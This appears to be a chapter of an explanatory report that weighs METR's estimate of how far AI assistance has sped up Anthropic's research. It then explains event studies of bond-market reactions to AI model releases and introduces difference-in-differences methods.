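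If an analyst assumes that the slope changed in October 2025 and estimates the change from Mythos Preview alone, a gap of 5.8 points after half a year implies 11.6 extra points a year. The new pace is then 25.2 points a year, or 1.85 times the old one. A single jump would therefore produce a ratio close to METR's estimate.

In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong thread, a reader redrew METR's chart in several ways. The reader accepts that METR's data rule out a jump alone, but finds that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace also fits well. The next table applies these explanations to Anthropic's line of 13.6 points a year.

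| Explanation | Points above the old line, April 2026 | October 2026 | October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump only | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Jump, then 1.63 times the old pace | 5.8 | 10.1 | 18.7 |
| No jump, 1.85 times the old pace from October 2025 | 5.8 | 11.6 | 23.2 |

By October 2026, the two explanations with a faster pace differ by only 1.5 points, about as much as a single model usually deviates from its trend, but they have different implications for the cause. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research. If that is right and Mythos was a jump, AI assistance can explain only the steeper line afterwards, not the whole factor of 1.9.

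### The weight on unreleased models

The case for a lasting change of slope depends heavily on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Model 2 finished training in July 2026, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. thezvi concedes that, with only the public models, one could still argue that capabilities jumped once at Mythos and the pace otherwise stayed the same. The nostalgebraist comment disputes this and finds Anthropic's late-2025 break in the ordinary ECI, using no internal data.

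Internal models are a sensible way to measure how fast a laboratory is progressing, because its best model is usually ahead of anything it sells. But the comparison must use the same kind of model before and after. According to dprkay, two unreleased models on METR's chart score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than the public models with the same dates. If the earlier period contains mostly public models and the latest months contain internal ones, that difference alone would add about 1.65/15 = 0.1 to the estimated ratio over one year.

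Anthropic's own estimates of the speed-up have risen. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document published with the model in September, put it at 1.5 times or more, thezvi reports. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) relays METR's explanation that its figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The three figures rest largely on the same models, and METR's interval includes all of them, so they aren't evidence that the speed-up itself grew from 1.5 to 1.9 within weeks.

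### What the AECI rewards

METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, where a grader can easily check the answer. Such tasks are also the easiest to train on. If Anthropic moved effort towards them after October 2025, the AECI would rise faster even if general progress did not speed up.

METR names the AECI's focus on such tasks as a reason its estimate could be too high, but it also gives reasons the estimate could be too low. The German version of the report's summary, in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months and that AECI growth has at times understated growth in real-world impact. The measurement problem is likely to get worse, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's review of public models two weeks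 later, concludes that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

### A slow start, or reasoning models arriving late

A ratio of 1.9 can result from unusually fast recent growth or unusually slow earlier growth. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low. The trend line on METR's chart rises 29 points a year, so a ratio of 1.9 implies an earlier pace of about 15. If Anthropic's normal pace were 20, the speed-up would be 29/20, or about 1.5 times. When METR included other laboratories' models, its estimate fell to 1.4, according to Lorica, as one would expect if part of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up with companies that had accelerated earlier.

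The nostalgebraist comment offers a rival explanation, that large-scale reinforcement learning may have accelerated both OpenAI and Anthropic, with Anthropic achieving it a year later. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024 and then stayed constant. Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025 and, as far as the sparse data show, has also been constant since. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because those available in 2024 were too weak. If the two accelerations had separate causes, one might expect the pace of the industry's frontier to have doubled twice, but it did not.

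This seems to me the most serious alternative in the public debate, and METR partly agrees with it. METR thinks that causes other than AI assistance probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution grew afterwards. If so, the event that made the trend steeper in October 2025 is mostly not what keeps it steep today, and a single ratio for the whole year combines the two effects.

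If a one-off change of training method caused the faster pace, the pace should stay constant or fall as the method matures, whereas if AI assistance is the cause, it should keep rising as the assistants improve, and teams that rely on them more should speed up more. Each laboratory releases so few models that one year of scores is too short to show whether the pace is still rising. A comparison between teams would be more informative, and METR had access to surveys by team and to records of which staff contributed to which advances. But most of the evidence that METR found most informative is not public, so outsiders can't see how far it favours either explanation.

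### Which kind of compute?

Anthropic has always increased its training compute, so compute can explain a faster pace only if it began growing at a faster rate. Suppose scores rise by the same number of points each time compute quadruples, and compute quadruples every year. To double the pace through compute alone, Anthropic would have to multiply its compute by 16 every year instead of 4. That change would be hard to miss in internal records, so METR's exclusion of training compute is probably the strongest causal claim in its assessment. METR had also expected not to find an overall acceleration, because research tends to bring diminishing returns and depends on growing compute.

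The exclusion doesn't cover the compute that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it accounts for much of what METR credits to AI. He uses a formula from a post by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

software progress ∝ labour<sup>0.55</sup> × experiment compute<sup>0.45</sup>

Labour here includes work by people and AI systems. The formula makes the two inputs complements because ideas and experiments are each useless without the other.

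On METR's estimates, the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, and AI assistance accounts for 80% of that increase, or 0.72. Without AI assistance, the pace would have been about 1.2, so AI multiplied it by about 1.6. If experiment compute followed its old path, AI must have multiplied effective labour by 1.6<sup>1/0.55</sup>, or about 2.4. But a company whose researchers produce more ideas has good reason to buy more compute to test them. If it scaled up both inputs equally, a factor of 1.6 in each would be enough, and labour would account for only 55% of their joint effect. AI's share of the acceleration would then be 0.55 × 80% = 44%, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that it is below half.

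Whether 80% or 44% is the better answer depends on what Anthropic would have done without AI assistance. It might not have bought the extra compute, in which case the speed-up from that compute should also be attributed to AI. If the company would have bought it anyway, for example because its revenue was growing, the compute is a separate cause. The dates of the purchase orders would help to distinguish these cases, since a company can't order hardware in response to a speed-up that hasn't happened yet. Tadepalli cares about the difference because, if extra compute caused much of the acceleration, governments could slow it by restricting compute.

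When inputs multiply each other, as in the invented experiment on reasoning models, there is no unique way to divide the credit among them. Attributing, say, 80% of a change to one input is meaningful only if we also state what else would have stayed the same.

### What employees report

The other way to support a causal claim is to examine the mechanism. If AI assistance doubled the pace of research, researchers should be getting much more done. METR's interviews and Anthropic's surveys are consistent with that. Employees told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant and rarely makes advances on its own.

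Their estimates of the effect are extreme. In informal polls on the company's Slack, users of the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as without AI. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that. The next table uses Greenblatt's formula to convert such claims into a pace of research, holding experiment compute fixed.

| Multiplier on research labour | Implied multiplier on the pace |
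|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 2.7 |
| 12 | 3.9 |

Even if AI caused all of a 1.9-times acceleration, the labour multiplier would only need to be about 3.2. The poll answers are therefore much too high to match the AECI, unless the formula gives labour too much weight or the gains have not yet reached finished models. The second explanation is plausible, since research done in October could not have improved a model that finished training in September. Still, METR regards the polls as very weak evidence. Employees answered with little effort, and a person who finishes tasks faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

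Earlier surveys had similar problems. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to publish the exact question and how long people had spent answering it. In a May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey on model use for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. In a separate METR (2026) survey published the same month, respondents reported a median speed-up of 3 times but said the value of their work had risen by only 1.4 to 2 times. People may use the time they save for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

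### What code output implies

Code is easier to count than productivity. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) concludes from standard economic models that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output.

A simple model of this kind treats output as code<sup>*s*</sup> × other work<sup>1−*s*</sup>, where *s* is the weight of coding in the job. If coding has a weight of one third and other work stays the same, 8 times as much code gives 8<sup>1/3</sup> = 2 times the output. With a weight of one fifth, it gives only 1.5 times. The calculation also holds only if each line is as useful as before. If AI systems write twice as many lines for the same function, useful code increases only 4 times, and output at a weight of one third rises to 1.6 times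 its earlier level. Kwa states the assumption about quality and notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

Even a firm figure would not prove that the extra code sped up capability research. Anthropic also writes code for its products, and a growing company merges more code because it employs more people. The count shows that AI assistance is widespread enough to matter, which METR's explanation requires, but that is far from enough to establish the explanation.

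### What randomized trials can add

Only an experiment removes the problem of simultaneous changes. METR ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed tasks from their own projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Because the two sets of tasks otherwise differed only by chance, a systematic difference in completion times had to come from AI. The developers took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust the Slack polls.

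In newer results that METR published in February 2026, developers who had taken part in the first trial needed 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits needed 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals are consistent with no effect and with a useful speed-up. The estimate for the returning developers has changed from a slowdown to a speed-up within about a year.

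Selection bias probably makes the newer estimates of time saved too low. By then, many developers disliked working without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of the participants told METR that they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without it. AI is likely to help most on those tasks. Suppose a developer has 100 equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for 50 of them but makes no difference to the rest, so the true average saving is 25%. If the developer withholds 30 of the tasks on which AI helps, the trial includes 20 tasks that AI speeds up and 50 that it doesn't, and the measured average saving falls to 20 × 50%/70, or 14%. Random assignment cannot correct this, because developers withhold the tasks before they are assigned.

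These trials also covered open-source programming with tools from 2025, while the researchers at Anthropic use much stronger models for different work. A small or uncertain effect in the trials is therefore weak evidence against METR's conclusion about late 2026, just as the rise in code output is weak evidence for it. A randomized trial inside a laboratory would be far more relevant. Anthropic could give its newest internal model to randomly chosen research teams a month before the others. The trial would need many teams and a better measure of research progress than code output. Teams also share results, so the late group would benefit from the early group's access. The company would also have to accept slower work in the waiting teams, which may be why no such trial has appeared.

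### Taking METR's word for it

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed more than half of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgement more than is ideal. It adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's remain uncertain about them.

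Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He also agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that is hard to determine precisely.

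Anthropic had sounded more certain in August, when its public risk report said that AI was accelerating its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version and thought it more likely too high than too low, but also called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

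The figures are closer than the wording suggests, partly because they don't all measure the same thing. METR's 1.9 is the speed-up from every cause, while Anthropic's statement in August covers only the effect of AI. If AI accounts for 80% of METR's speed-up, AI alone multiplied the pace by about 1.6, which is still below 2. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of its progress "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands against its safety policy. That analysis would help with attribution only if it separated the effect of AI assistance from the growth of experiment compute and the gains from training methods.

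## Market reactions to model releases

Anyone can look up a bond yield or a share price, whereas outsiders can't check most of METR's evidence about Anthropic. Markets also provide about 250 daily prices a year, while reasoning models have set only seven or eight capability records a year. Several economists have therefore used the kind of event study their field developed for company news to look for the effect of model releases in financial data.

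A study of market reactions measures investors' beliefs, not what AI systems can do, because prices respond to surprises. At best, a price change shows that investors learned something from a release and thought it mattered for profits or the whole economy.

### Abnormal returns

*Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) sets out the classical method. The analyst first picks an event window, the days on which the news could have affected the share price. It usually includes the day after the announcement, because companies may publish results after the market has closed. The analyst then estimates how the share normally behaves from an estimation window, such as the 250 trading days before the event window. The two windows shouldn't overlap, or the event would affect the estimate of normal behaviour.

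The simplest estimate of a normal return is the share's average daily return. The market model is often more precise because it removes movements that the share has in common with the rest of the market. With *R* for the share's return and *M* for the market's, a regression over the estimation window gives *α* and *β*. The abnormal return on day *t* is then

AR<sub>*t*</sub> = *R*<sub>*t*</sub> − (*α* + *β*·*M*<sub>*t*</sub>)

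and the cumulative abnormal return (CAR) is the sum of the abnormal returns over the event window. Suppose an invented company with *α* = 0.02% and *β* = 1.2 announces a new product.

| Day | Market return | Share return | Normal return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 3.0% | 0.62% | 2.38% |
| 1 | −1.0% | −0.5% | −1.18% | 0.68% |

The cumulative abnormal return (CAR) is 3.06%. The second day adds to it because the share fell less than it normally would have on such a bad day for the market.

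If daily abnormal returns are independent and have standard deviation *σ*, a CAR over *L* days has a standard error of *σ*√*L*. With *σ* = 1.5%, that is 2.1% for two days, so a CAR of 3.06% after one announcement could easily be chance. Averaging over *N* separate events reduces the standard error:

SE(average CAR) = *σ* × √(*L*/*N*)

With 20 similar announcements it would be only 0.47%.

MacKinlay applied the method to 600 quarterly earnings announcements by 30 large American companies. He called an announcement good news if earnings beat analysts' forecasts by more than 2.5%, and bad news if they fell short by more than 2.5%. On the day of the announcement, the average abnormal return was 0.97% after good news and −0.68% after bad news, each with a standard error of about 0.10%. By the day before a good announcement, the average cumulative abnormal return (CAR) had already reached 1.00%,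 about as much as the announcement day added.

Sorting the announcements by type of news was essential. The average across all 600 is 0.01%, because the reactions to good and bad news cancel out. An analyst who pooled the announcements would have concluded that investors ignore earnings.

### Why long windows lose power

Each extra day in the event window adds noise, even if all the news arrived on one day. MacKinlay calculated that a study of 50 events has a 94% chance of detecting a 1% abnormal return with daily data, but only a 35% chance with weekly data and 12% with monthly data.

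The same applies to bonds, where analysts usually study changes in the yield, measured in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The yield is the annual return from buying a bond at today's price and holding it until it is repaid, so it falls when the price rises. Suppose the daily changes in a long-term yield have a standard deviation of 6 basis points and a study covers 30 releases whose windows don't overlap. The last column uses the earlier multiplier of 2.8 for 80% power.

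| Event window | Daily changes | Standard error, basis points | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event day only | 1 | 1.1 | 3 |
| 5 days on each side | 11 | 3.6 | 10 |
| 15 days on each side | 31 | 6.1 | 17 |
| 30 days on each side | 61 | 8.6 | 24 |

A fall of 10 basis points would be obvious in a one-day window but hard to distinguish from chance in either of the two longer windows. If the true effect were 5 basis points, an estimate from the 15-day study would have to be at least 12 basis points to be significant, so any significant estimate would be more than twice the true effect.

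However, a short window can miss the reaction. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, gives the example of R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. Shares in the chip maker Nvidia fell sharply a week later, on 27 January, and commentators attributed the fall to R1. Investors may need days to work out what a model can do, and they may hear about it before its release. Studies of AI releases therefore use windows of several weeks, even though longer windows add noise.

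### Thirty releases and the bond market

The main study of this kind is *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025; substantially revised July 2026). It uses government bonds because share prices reflect beliefs about both a company's profits and the economy as a whole. The payments on a government bond are fixed, so its price mostly reflects how much investors value money in the future compared with money now.

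Standard theory predicts that long-term yields will rise if people expect AI either to make them much richer or to kill everyone. In both cases, people have less reason to save, so interest rates must rise to attract lenders.

The 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major new version of its flagship model. These four laboratories appeared most consistently near the top of Arena, a public ranking based on users' preferences. Sixteen of the dates are in 2025. The outcomes are yields on ordinary Treasury bonds and on TIPS, Treasury bonds whose payments rise with inflation.

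On average, Treasury yields fell around the releases, by more than 10 basis points at some maturities. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release and lasted about six weeks after it. The simple theory predicts that yields should instead rise if AI releases make investors expect faster growth or greater danger.

Simple averages count some days several times because the event windows overlap. The main results therefore come from a regression that Andrews and Farboodi adapted from Björkegren. With *Δy*<sub>*t*</sub> for the change in a yield on day *t*, it is

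*Δy*<sub>*t*</sub> = Σ<sub>releases</sub> Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *α*<sub>*j*</sub> × [1 if day *t* is *j* trading days after that release, otherwise 0] + error

where *j* runs from −30 to 30 in the baseline version. Each *α*<sub>*j*</sub> is the typical change on one day of the window, and adding them up from day −30 gives the cumulative change. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, two trading days after Claude Opus 4.1 and 21 after Grok 4. The regression treats the change in yields that day as *α*<sub>0</sub> + *α*<sub>2</sub> + *α*<sub>21</sub>.

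This separates the releases properly only if each one has the same effect and the effects add up. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that otherwise the coefficients mix effects from different days of the window, but they prefer an imperfect correction to none. The windows overlap heavily. Thirty windows of 61 days would need 1,830 trading days to fit without overlapping, and there were only about 760 between the first release and the last. About nine in ten of those days are within 30 trading days of a release, which leaves few ordinary days for comparison.

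### Three tests and their assumptions

The usual standard errors are unreliable with so few events, so Andrews and Farboodi use three other tests. Each gives valid p-values in small samples if its own assumptions hold.

The permutation test compares the estimate with estimates at random dates:

1. Draw random trading days within each calendar year, as many as there were releases in that year.
2. Run the regression with these placebo dates in place of the real ones.
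3. Repeat 5,000 times.
4. Find the share of placebo estimates that are further out in the same tail as the real one, and double it for a two-sided p-value.

Keeping the number of dates per year fixed matters because releases became much more frequent, so an unrestricted draw would compare a sample mostly from 2025 with placebo samples spread evenly over three years. The test assumes that laboratories' release dates within a year are as good as random, but releases cluster. In November 2025, GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro came out within five trading days, perhaps because laboratories respond to each other. Clustered dates contain less independent information than scattered ones, and the random draws don't reproduce the clustering, so the p-values may be too small.

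The time-shift test avoids that problem by keeping the release dates fixed. It moves the whole series of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days and runs the regression again for each shift. If the releases have nothing to do with yields, the correctly aligned series should give a result much like those from the shifted series. The test needs no assumption about how laboratories choose dates, but it assumes that daily yield changes behave in the same way throughout the period. That is doubtful, since the Federal Reserve was still raising interest rates at the start and cutting them by the end. The longest shift also needs 199 trading days of later data, so the test uses only the 22 releases up to early July 2025.

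The third test is the rank correlation between the change in yields around each release and the change in a forecast of AI progress. It is discussed with the forecasts below.

Each of the first two tests covers seven maturities of ordinary Treasury bonds and five of TIPS. If these were twelve independent tests and releases had no effect, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup>, or 46%. Yields at different maturities move together, so the real chance is lower, but still more than 5%. Andrews and Farboodi correct for this by taking the largest fall and the largest rise among the twelve series and comparing them with the largest falls and rises in the placebo samples. This gives one p-value for each method and window.

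| Event window | Permutation | Time shift |
|---|---|---|
| 15 trading days on each side | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| 30 trading days on each side | 0.132 | 0.150 |

Before the correction, the 15-day permutation p-value for 20-year Treasury bonds was below 0.005. After it, only one of the four results passes the 5% threshold. Considering both windows also requires a correction for having two chances to find a significant result. Andrews and Farboodi suggest doubling each test's smaller p-value, which gives 0.078 for the permutation test and 0.16 for the time-shift test.

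The baseline 30-day window gives weaker results than the 15-day window. Andrews and Farboodi note that the shorter window makes sense if most of the reaction comes in the last 15 days before a release. They base this on the same yields they are testing, which weakens the argument. But 15 days was already their preferred window in 2025, so they did not introduce it to strengthen the result.

### How much depends on the list of releases

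The first version of the study appeared in *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025). It covered only 2023 and 2024 but included DeepSeek as a fifth laboratory. It listed 17 dates and used the 15 whose whole event window fell within those two years. Long-term yields fell by more than 12 basis points on average. For 20-year bonds, the p-value was 0.020 in the 15-day window and 0.110 in a 5-day window. These p-values are not corrected for the number of maturities tested.

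Only 11 of the 17 dates appear in the 2026 list. The three DeepSeek models are gone, and three others have different dates.

| Model | Date in the 2025 version | Date in the 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 1.5 | 28 March 2024 | 15 May 2024 |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 12 September 2024, as o1-preview |
| Gemini 2.0 | 11 December 2024 | 30 January 2025, as Gemini 2.0 Flash |

Each choice is defensible, since a laboratory may announce a model, release a preview and open it to everyone on different days. But in all three cases, the old and new 15-day windows share no trading days. Yields still fall on average with the new list, which is reassuring, but the method and the years also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the list. When Andrews and Farboodi add 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek, the main pattern remains but is less statistically significant.

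The average effect disappears when the list of releases is much broader. In a paper revised in January 2026, Björkegren studied 47 releases between late 2022 and 2025. Of these, 24 were closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, and 23 were open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Andrews and Farboodi's first list was almost entirely closed models, so he added open ones from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral, Google and OpenAI. His regression is similar, with 15 days on each side of a release and a constant for the trend.

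| Releases | Change in the 30-year yield, basis points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | −13 to −18 | 0.01 or less |
| Open-weight | +11 to +15 | 0.04 to 0.08 |
| Difference | 27 to 30 | Below 0.01 |

For all 47 releases, the average effect is close to zero. The difference between open and closed releases is also significant in a permutation test that randomly reassigns the dates to the two groups. Leaving out one or two releases from each group doesn't change the direction of the difference, but for some combinations it is no longer significant. In the study's own simulations, the 95% intervals contain the true value only about 91% to 92% of the time, so the standard errors are slightly too small.

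Björkegren also split the releases by the model's Arena score and by its distance from the best model available, and split the open releases by whether the laboratory was Chinese. None of these splits explained the difference. Investors may expect open models to spread AI through the economy differently, for example by leading many firms to borrow and build their own systems. Or the release dates may have coincided with unrelated movements in yields.

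The large total size of the estimated effects is one reason to take coincidence seriously. According to Björkegren, the earlier results imply that the releases of 2023 and 2024 lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points. But yields ended 2024 higher than they started 2023, so they must have risen by more than 1.5 points on other days. Many open-weight releases came between the closed ones, so the windows around the open-weight releases would include some of those rises even if neither kind of release had any effect.

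### Faster and slower releases

A release can be good or bad news about AI progress, like the earnings announcements in MacKinlay's example. To separate the two, Andrews and Farboodi use Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. They use one question, on when the first general AI system will appear, with "general" defined by a demanding conversation test, robotic skills and a set of knowledge benchmarks. They label a release "faster" if the median forecast moved earlier over the 15 trading days on each side of the release, and "slower" if the forecast moved later. This gives 17 faster and 13 slower releases.

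| Corrected p-value | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster releases | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Slower releases | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence for a fall is stronger around faster releases than around all releases combined. There is no sign of a change around slower releases beyond what chance would produce.

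However, these results don't show that the two groups differ. Suppose yields fell by 15 basis points around faster releases, with a standard error of 6, and by 5 around slower ones, with a standard error of 8. The first fall is significant (*p* = 0.01) and the second is not (*p* = 0.53). But the difference is 10 basis points with a standard error of √(6² + 8²) = 10, so it could easily be chance (*p* = 0.32). Smaller groups have larger standard errors, which makes a null result among the 13 slower releases more likely in any case.

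Andrews and Farboodi test the relationship more directly with a rank correlation. They rank the releases by the change in yield and again by the change in the median forecast date, both from lowest to highest, and correlate the two rankings. A positive correlation means that yields tended to fall more when the forecast date moved earlier. They then shuffle one ranking 5,000 times to see how often chance produces a correlation at least as strong.

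In the 15-day window, the correlation is 0.59 for 20-year Treasury bonds and 0.61 for 10-year TIPS, and the corrected p-value across all maturities is 0.003. In the 30-day window, most correlations are below 0.25 and the corrected p-value is 0.441.

Shuffling is valid only if every ordering of the releases was equally likely. This condition fails if neighbouring releases have similar values of both measures, as they must when their windows overlap. Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro came out on 17 and 18 November 2025, so their windows, which run 15 days either side of release, share 30 of 31 days, and the test counts almost the same movement twice. Treating releases within five trading days of each other as one event would leave 23 events instead of 30. The p-value of 0.003 probably overstates the evidence, though a correlation of 0.6 would be significant even with 23 independent events.

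Björkegren tested directly for a difference between faster and slower releases, using his longer list, and found no meaningful one. This doesn't refute Andrews and Farboodi, because his list includes open-weight models, which may have the opposite effect. But the difference appears in only one of the two event lists.

### Other news, release timing and leaks

Many things move bond yields, and a few large shocks alone could produce an average fall. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released the first Claude on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Andrews and Farboodi therefore reran the regression, leaving out each possible set of one, two or three dates in turn. Leaving out any single date does not much change the size of the fall around faster releases. When certain pairs or trios are left out, yields still fall, but the result is no longer significant.

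They also added controls for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of economic news, each with its values over the previous fifteen days. The fall around faster releases remained significant at longer maturities. The direction was the same in 2022–23, 2024 and 2025 separately, so the pattern does not come from a single episode, although the 2024 estimate depends on only three faster releases. The controls are quite crude, though, and a central banker's speech or a change in government borrowing could affect long-term yields without showing up in any of them.

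Laboratories might also choose release dates that coincide with market-moving events. The ordinary permutation test would then be invalid, because it assumes random dates. Andrews and Farboodi therefore drew placebo dates from other calendars, including those of Federal Reserve meetings, inflation and employment reports, Treasury auctions and large technology companies' annual conferences. The fall around faster releases was still unusual at long maturities. Overlap with one of those calendars is therefore unlikely to explain the fall, but laboratories could time their releases in ways that don't follow any calendar.

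Leaks may explain the early fall in yields. METR received a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before its release, and British and American government institutes tested o1 in advance. Andrews and Farboodi argue that leaks before the window opens would bias their estimates towards zero, because the estimates would miss part of the reaction. That is right if a leak caused the early fall, but yields may already have been falling for another reason. A few testers also seem unlikely to be able to move one of the world's most liquid markets two weeks before a release, although widespread rumours might.

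The size of the movements is harder to reconcile with releases being important news. In the 2025 version, Andrews and Farboodi expected yields to move more than usual around releases, in either direction, but they found movements of ordinary size, mostly downward. For 30-year bonds, the average absolute change in the 15-day window had a p-value of 0.333. The 2026 version finds no unusual trading volume in Treasury bonds, and little reaction in the S&P 500 or Nvidia's shares.

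A consistent fall in yields around releases is also surprising, because investors learn from the past. A fall of 10 basis points raises the price of a 20-year zero-coupon bond by about 2%. If investors had noticed the pattern, they could have bought such bonds shortly before each expected release, and their buying would have raised prices earlier until the gain around the release disappeared. Investors may have been surprised in the same direction many times in three years, but the data would look much the same if releases had coincided with falling yields by chance.

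### Rival readings of falling yields

Andrews and Farboodi first interpret the effect with a model in which one representative investor stands for the whole economy. In this model, if the effect is real, the lower yields mean that investors expect slower consumption growth, are less certain about it, or think an extreme outcome is less likely. Extreme outcomes include both human extinction and unlimited plenty, since bonds would be useless in either. Andrews and Farboodi's estimates suggest that uncertainty plays little part.

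If slower expected growth is the whole explanation, the average release lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, or 1.47 points over 30 releases. If a lower probability of extinction or unlimited plenty is the whole explanation, the average release lowered that annual probability by 0.098 percentage points, or 2.93 points in total. Investors would then have had to put the probability at nearly 3% a year in November 2022, unless it kept rising between releases. Andrews and Farboodi find the assumptions implausible and the effects surprisingly large.

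Comparing ordinary Treasury bonds with TIPS of the same maturity can rule out extreme outcomes as the only cause. Both would be worthless after extinction, so a change in its probability should leave the ratio of their prices unchanged. But ordinary bonds became more expensive relative to TIPS at long maturities, which suggests that investors expected lower inflation in the distant future, though the change is only marginally significant.

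Other explanations allow investors to expect faster growth while yields fall.

| Explanation | How good news about AI lowers yields |
|---|---|
| Unequal gains | AI enriches shareholders, while the households that buy safe bonds expect to earn less and save more |
| Saving by the rich | AI makes wealthy households richer, and they save much of the gain |
| Safer public debt | Faster growth raises tax revenue, so investors worry less about the government's debt |

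The economist Caleb Maresca proposed a model of the first kind and Ricardo Caballero one of the second. For the third, *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) calculates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would lower Treasury yields by about 70 basis points if investors fully took it into account. If the effect is proportional, a fall of 10 basis points would need only 0.014 percentage points of extra growth. This change in expected growth is more believable than the one the representative-investor model requires, and has the opposite sign.

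The evidence for the third explanation is weak, though. If investors had become less worried about public debt, the price of insurance against an American government default should have fallen, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong movement in it. Some economists also expect good news about AI to raise yields, because firms would borrow more to invest. A fall in yields therefore doesn't even show whether investors expect AI to raise or lower growth.

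None of these explanations accounts for why yields did not rise around slower releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases were not really bad news. On another Metaculus question, about whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the forecast probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around faster releases and 0.5 points around slower ones. But forecasters already put that probability above 95% by autumn 2023, so almost all of this evidence comes from releases in 2022 and 2023.

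## Comparing affected and unaffected groups

The bond-market studies compare days near a release with other days, so unrelated news on the same days can distort the result. Difference-in-differences deals with this by adding a second group that the event did not affect. If other influences move both groups equally, the analyst can subtract them. With *T* for the average outcome in the affected group and *C* for the average in the comparison group, the estimate is

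effect = (*T* after − *T* before) − (*C* after − *C* before)

Suppose a country blocks an AI coding tool, and a neighbouring country does not.

| Tasks finished per developer per month | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the block | 40 | 43 | +3 |
| Neighbouring country | 30 | 36 | +6 |

The estimated effect is 3 − 6 = −3 tasks a month. An analyst who looked only at the first country would have concluded that the block raised output.

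The calculation depends on three assumptions:

- **Parallel trends.** Without the block, output would have risen by 6 tasks in both countries.
- **No anticipation.** Developers did not change their behaviour before the block, for example by rushing to finish work while they still had the tool.
- **No spillover.** The block did not affect the neighbouring country. If customers moved their contracts there and this caused 2 of its 6 extra tasks, the true effect is 3 − 4 = −1.

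Whether trends are parallel also depends on the scale. If output would have grown by the same percentage in both countries, rather than by the same number of tasks, the first country would have reached 40 × 1.2 = 48 tasks without the block, so the effect is −5 tasks.

With many people and dates, analysts usually estimate the effect by regression:

*Y*<sub>*it*</sub> = *α*<sub>*i*</sub> + *λ*<sub>*t*</sub> + *β*·*D*<sub>*it*</sub> + error

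Here *α*<sub>*i*</sub> is a constant for each person or group, *λ*<sub>*t*</sub> is a constant for each date, and *D* is 1 for affected units after the event and 0 otherwise. The effect is *β*.
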